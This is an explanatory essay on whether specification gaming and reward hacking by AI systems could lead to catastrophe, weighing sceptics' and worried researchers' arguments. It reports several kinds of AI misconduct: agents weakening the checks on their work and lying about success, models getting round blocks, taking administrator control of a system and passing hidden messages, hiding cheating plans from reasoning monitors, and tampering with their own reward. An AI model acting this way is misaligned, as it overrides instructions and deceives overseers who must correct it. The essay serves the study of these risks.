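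Accurate simulators have led to discoveries outside games too. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that looked for new quantum optics experiments by combining simulated laboratory parts. Krenn was sure that the allowed parts could produce entanglement of at most nine dimensions (a measure of how many correlated states the particles share), but the program found a way to produce ten. After several days of discussion with his adviser, Krenn realised that the simulator was right and that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about.

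But few tasks are as well defined as Go, and even exact mathematics runs on computers that have flaws. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs with the help of a language model, worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. A computer can check an answer exactly, and FunSearch made the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that it had also produced programs that exploited the test. One located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the task easier.

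Robots trained in simulation are the better example for someone sceptical of the risk from powerful AI, because they work even though their simulators are inexact. But engineers know the main errors in those simulators, and a robot with a bad policy falls over, so the failure is obvious. It's much less clear that developers will know the main errors in the training environment of an AI that runs a company or advises a government, or that its failures will be as obvious.

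### Does a small error do only small harm?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether an imperfect objective would lead to disaster. People's values already differ somewhat, and an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse to live under than another person. The risk therefore depends on whether people can align AI closely enough, even if not perfectly, and Grace points out that nobody knows how close that is.

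Grace compares values with faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory may leave out something just as important. Systems that learn from large numbers of photographs hardly ever make that kind of mistake. (Grace did once see a generated face that was neon green goo.)

This is a good argument about systems that imitate, such as an image generator that produces typical faces. A search would instead look through a huge number of images for the one that a learned model of faces rates highest, which could be a rare green face.

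A team at OpenAI saw a similar failure when it accidentally optimized a language model too hard against a second model that scored text for positive sentiment. According to Dharna and colleagues, the language model learned to turn every story into a wedding party. The second model presumably scored ordinary text reasonably well, but it gave its highest scores to wedding parties, which nobody wanted in every story.

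Grace answers that useful AI may not search very hard. A system built from many learned reactions could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Buyers would also have a reason to prefer such a system, because one that pursues a slightly wrong goal too effectively becomes a nuisance long before it could cause a catastrophe. If so, the third step fails. This answer is less persuasive now than it was in 2022. Rogero lists several AI agents that looked for other ways to cheat after engineers blocked one.

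Grace's other well-known objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and have aims that don't match everyone else's, yet people mostly keep the resulting problems under control. There may be good reasons why AI is different, such as that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, but Grace says the argument then has to include those reasons. The point is fair, and it raises the question of whether an AI would refuse a harmful shortcut as an employee might.

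In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that slightly restating the argument removes them. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Grace still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and objects mainly to treating it as overwhelmingly likely.

A seriously wrong goal can still be harmless. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race. Its goal was completely wrong, but gaining power over people would not have earned it any points.

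*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection more precisely. It argues that misaligned AI would lead to a permanent loss of human control only if it were misaligned in a much stronger sense than usual, giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. A mis-specified reward might produce an AI like that, but evidence that rewards are often mis-specified doesn't show that it will. The usual reply is that an AI acting in the open world, unlike the boat, could get more reward by preventing people from switching it off. That claim is about the AI's goals and opportunities, and counting simulator exploits can't settle it.

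### Do failures show before the stakes are high?

Sims saw the twitching, and the physicists noticed the strain on their coils. Sceptics expect developers to keep noticing such problems. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines a cleaning robot that earns reward only for removing dust. It would throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. He argues that its makers would notice this long before it became "a superintelligent dust destroyer", and that nobody would deploy it.

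Garfinkel argues more broadly that training shapes a system's capabilities and goals together, so engineers don't build a capable system first and choose its goal afterward. A team that can't give a robot roughly the right goal won't get a useful robot. If AI also improves gradually, less capable systems will show the same faults on a smaller scale first.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that the risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so companies and governments have many chances to step in. On this view, a search may find a harmful strategy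 in a laboratory, but someone still has to put it to use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can start gradually and still differ from earlier ones.

Garfinkel describes a weakness in his own argument. A city-planning system could be trained well enough that it appears to share a human planner's goals, but it might still be subtly wrong in ways too complicated for anyone to see. He told Lempel and colleagues that there could be an "unhappy valley" between systems too bad to deploy and systems good enough to trust.

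A physics error usually shows up on the first day in the real world, but a measurement error can stay hidden for as long as people rely on the same measurement. Rogero mentions models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans that had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. The models looked accurate until researchers tried them on unfamiliar scans.

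Current AI systems cheat after release, so testing during development doesn't catch everything. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* (2026) reports more than 3,000 examples of reward hacking in ordinary use, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. It argues that the losses are small only because the work people give AI is still small.

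A sceptic could also cite those 3,000 examples, since they are the early warnings that Garfinkel predicted, ones that do little harm. Whether they are reassuring depends on what developers manage to do about them.

### Do the repairs ever run out?

*AN #80*, an issue of a newsletter about AI alignment, summarises the researcher Rohin Shah's optimistic view that people will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. Shah says people are likely to disagree about whether developers will solve the problems or just apply quick fixes that stop working as AI improves.

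If the environment and the amount of search stay the same, developers eventually run out of exploits to repair, but a larger search can find rarer ones. Suppose a system has five exploits that turn up in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 candidates, five more that turn up in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on. Every tenfold increase in search would uncover roughly five more exploits, a steady workload that a competent team could handle. If each rarer band instead held twice as many exploits as the last, the workload would double with every tenfold increase. Nobody has measured whether real systems are closer to the first case or the second, and the answer probably differs between a physics engine and the internet.

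Some recent evidence is discouraging. Rogero reports that when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the team's agents tried other commands to get round the block. At OpenAI, models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026, then fixed the vulnerabilities and carried on training. Within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks on Hugging Face followed soon after.

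A repair can also hide an exploit without removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for plans to cheat. If developers also use the monitor's output as part of the training reward, models can learn to keep the plan out of the text and cheat anyway. Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining after each new exploit can't reliably prevent the next one.

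That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for narrow systems. The tokamak needed one repair, and hardening the environment greatly reduced cheating in Thaman's tests. But those repairs worked by removing the opportunity to cheat, which is easy when an agent controls a few magnetic coils and much harder when it can write and run any program.

### Do systems that understand an intention act on it?

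Garfinkel notes that machine learning already teaches systems behaviour too subtle for anyone to write down, which is a reason for hope. For example, an AI that had learned what people want from a clean house would not need a rule against ripping open the cushions.

Understanding is clearly not enough by itself. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models cheated in 80% of attempts at a task. METR then added various requests to the prompt:

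| Added to the prompt | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The figures are consistent with about 20 attempts per prompt, and with so few, differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance. But none of the requests in the table came close to stopping the cheating. Some models refer to such instructions in their written reasoning and still don't follow them.

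Training a model against a score may lead it to act on what the score rewards, even when it has separately learned what people want. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, gave versions of the reasoning model o3 different information about what the users and developer wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the grading program rewarded something that conflicted with the human instructions, o3 strongly favoured what would be rewarded, and this tendency grew as training went on.

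This also makes exploits by language models potentially more serious than those in a physics engine. A simulated creature that learns to exploit Euler integration learns nothing that would help it exploit anything else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which models could game their training in minor ways, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. Anthropic likewise found that models that learned to cheat on tasks became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

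But whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour seems to depend partly on how the model interprets the cheating. When Anthropic told models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, they still cheated but misbehaved less in other situations. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. The method has known gaps, and Anthropic recommends it only in combination with other defences.
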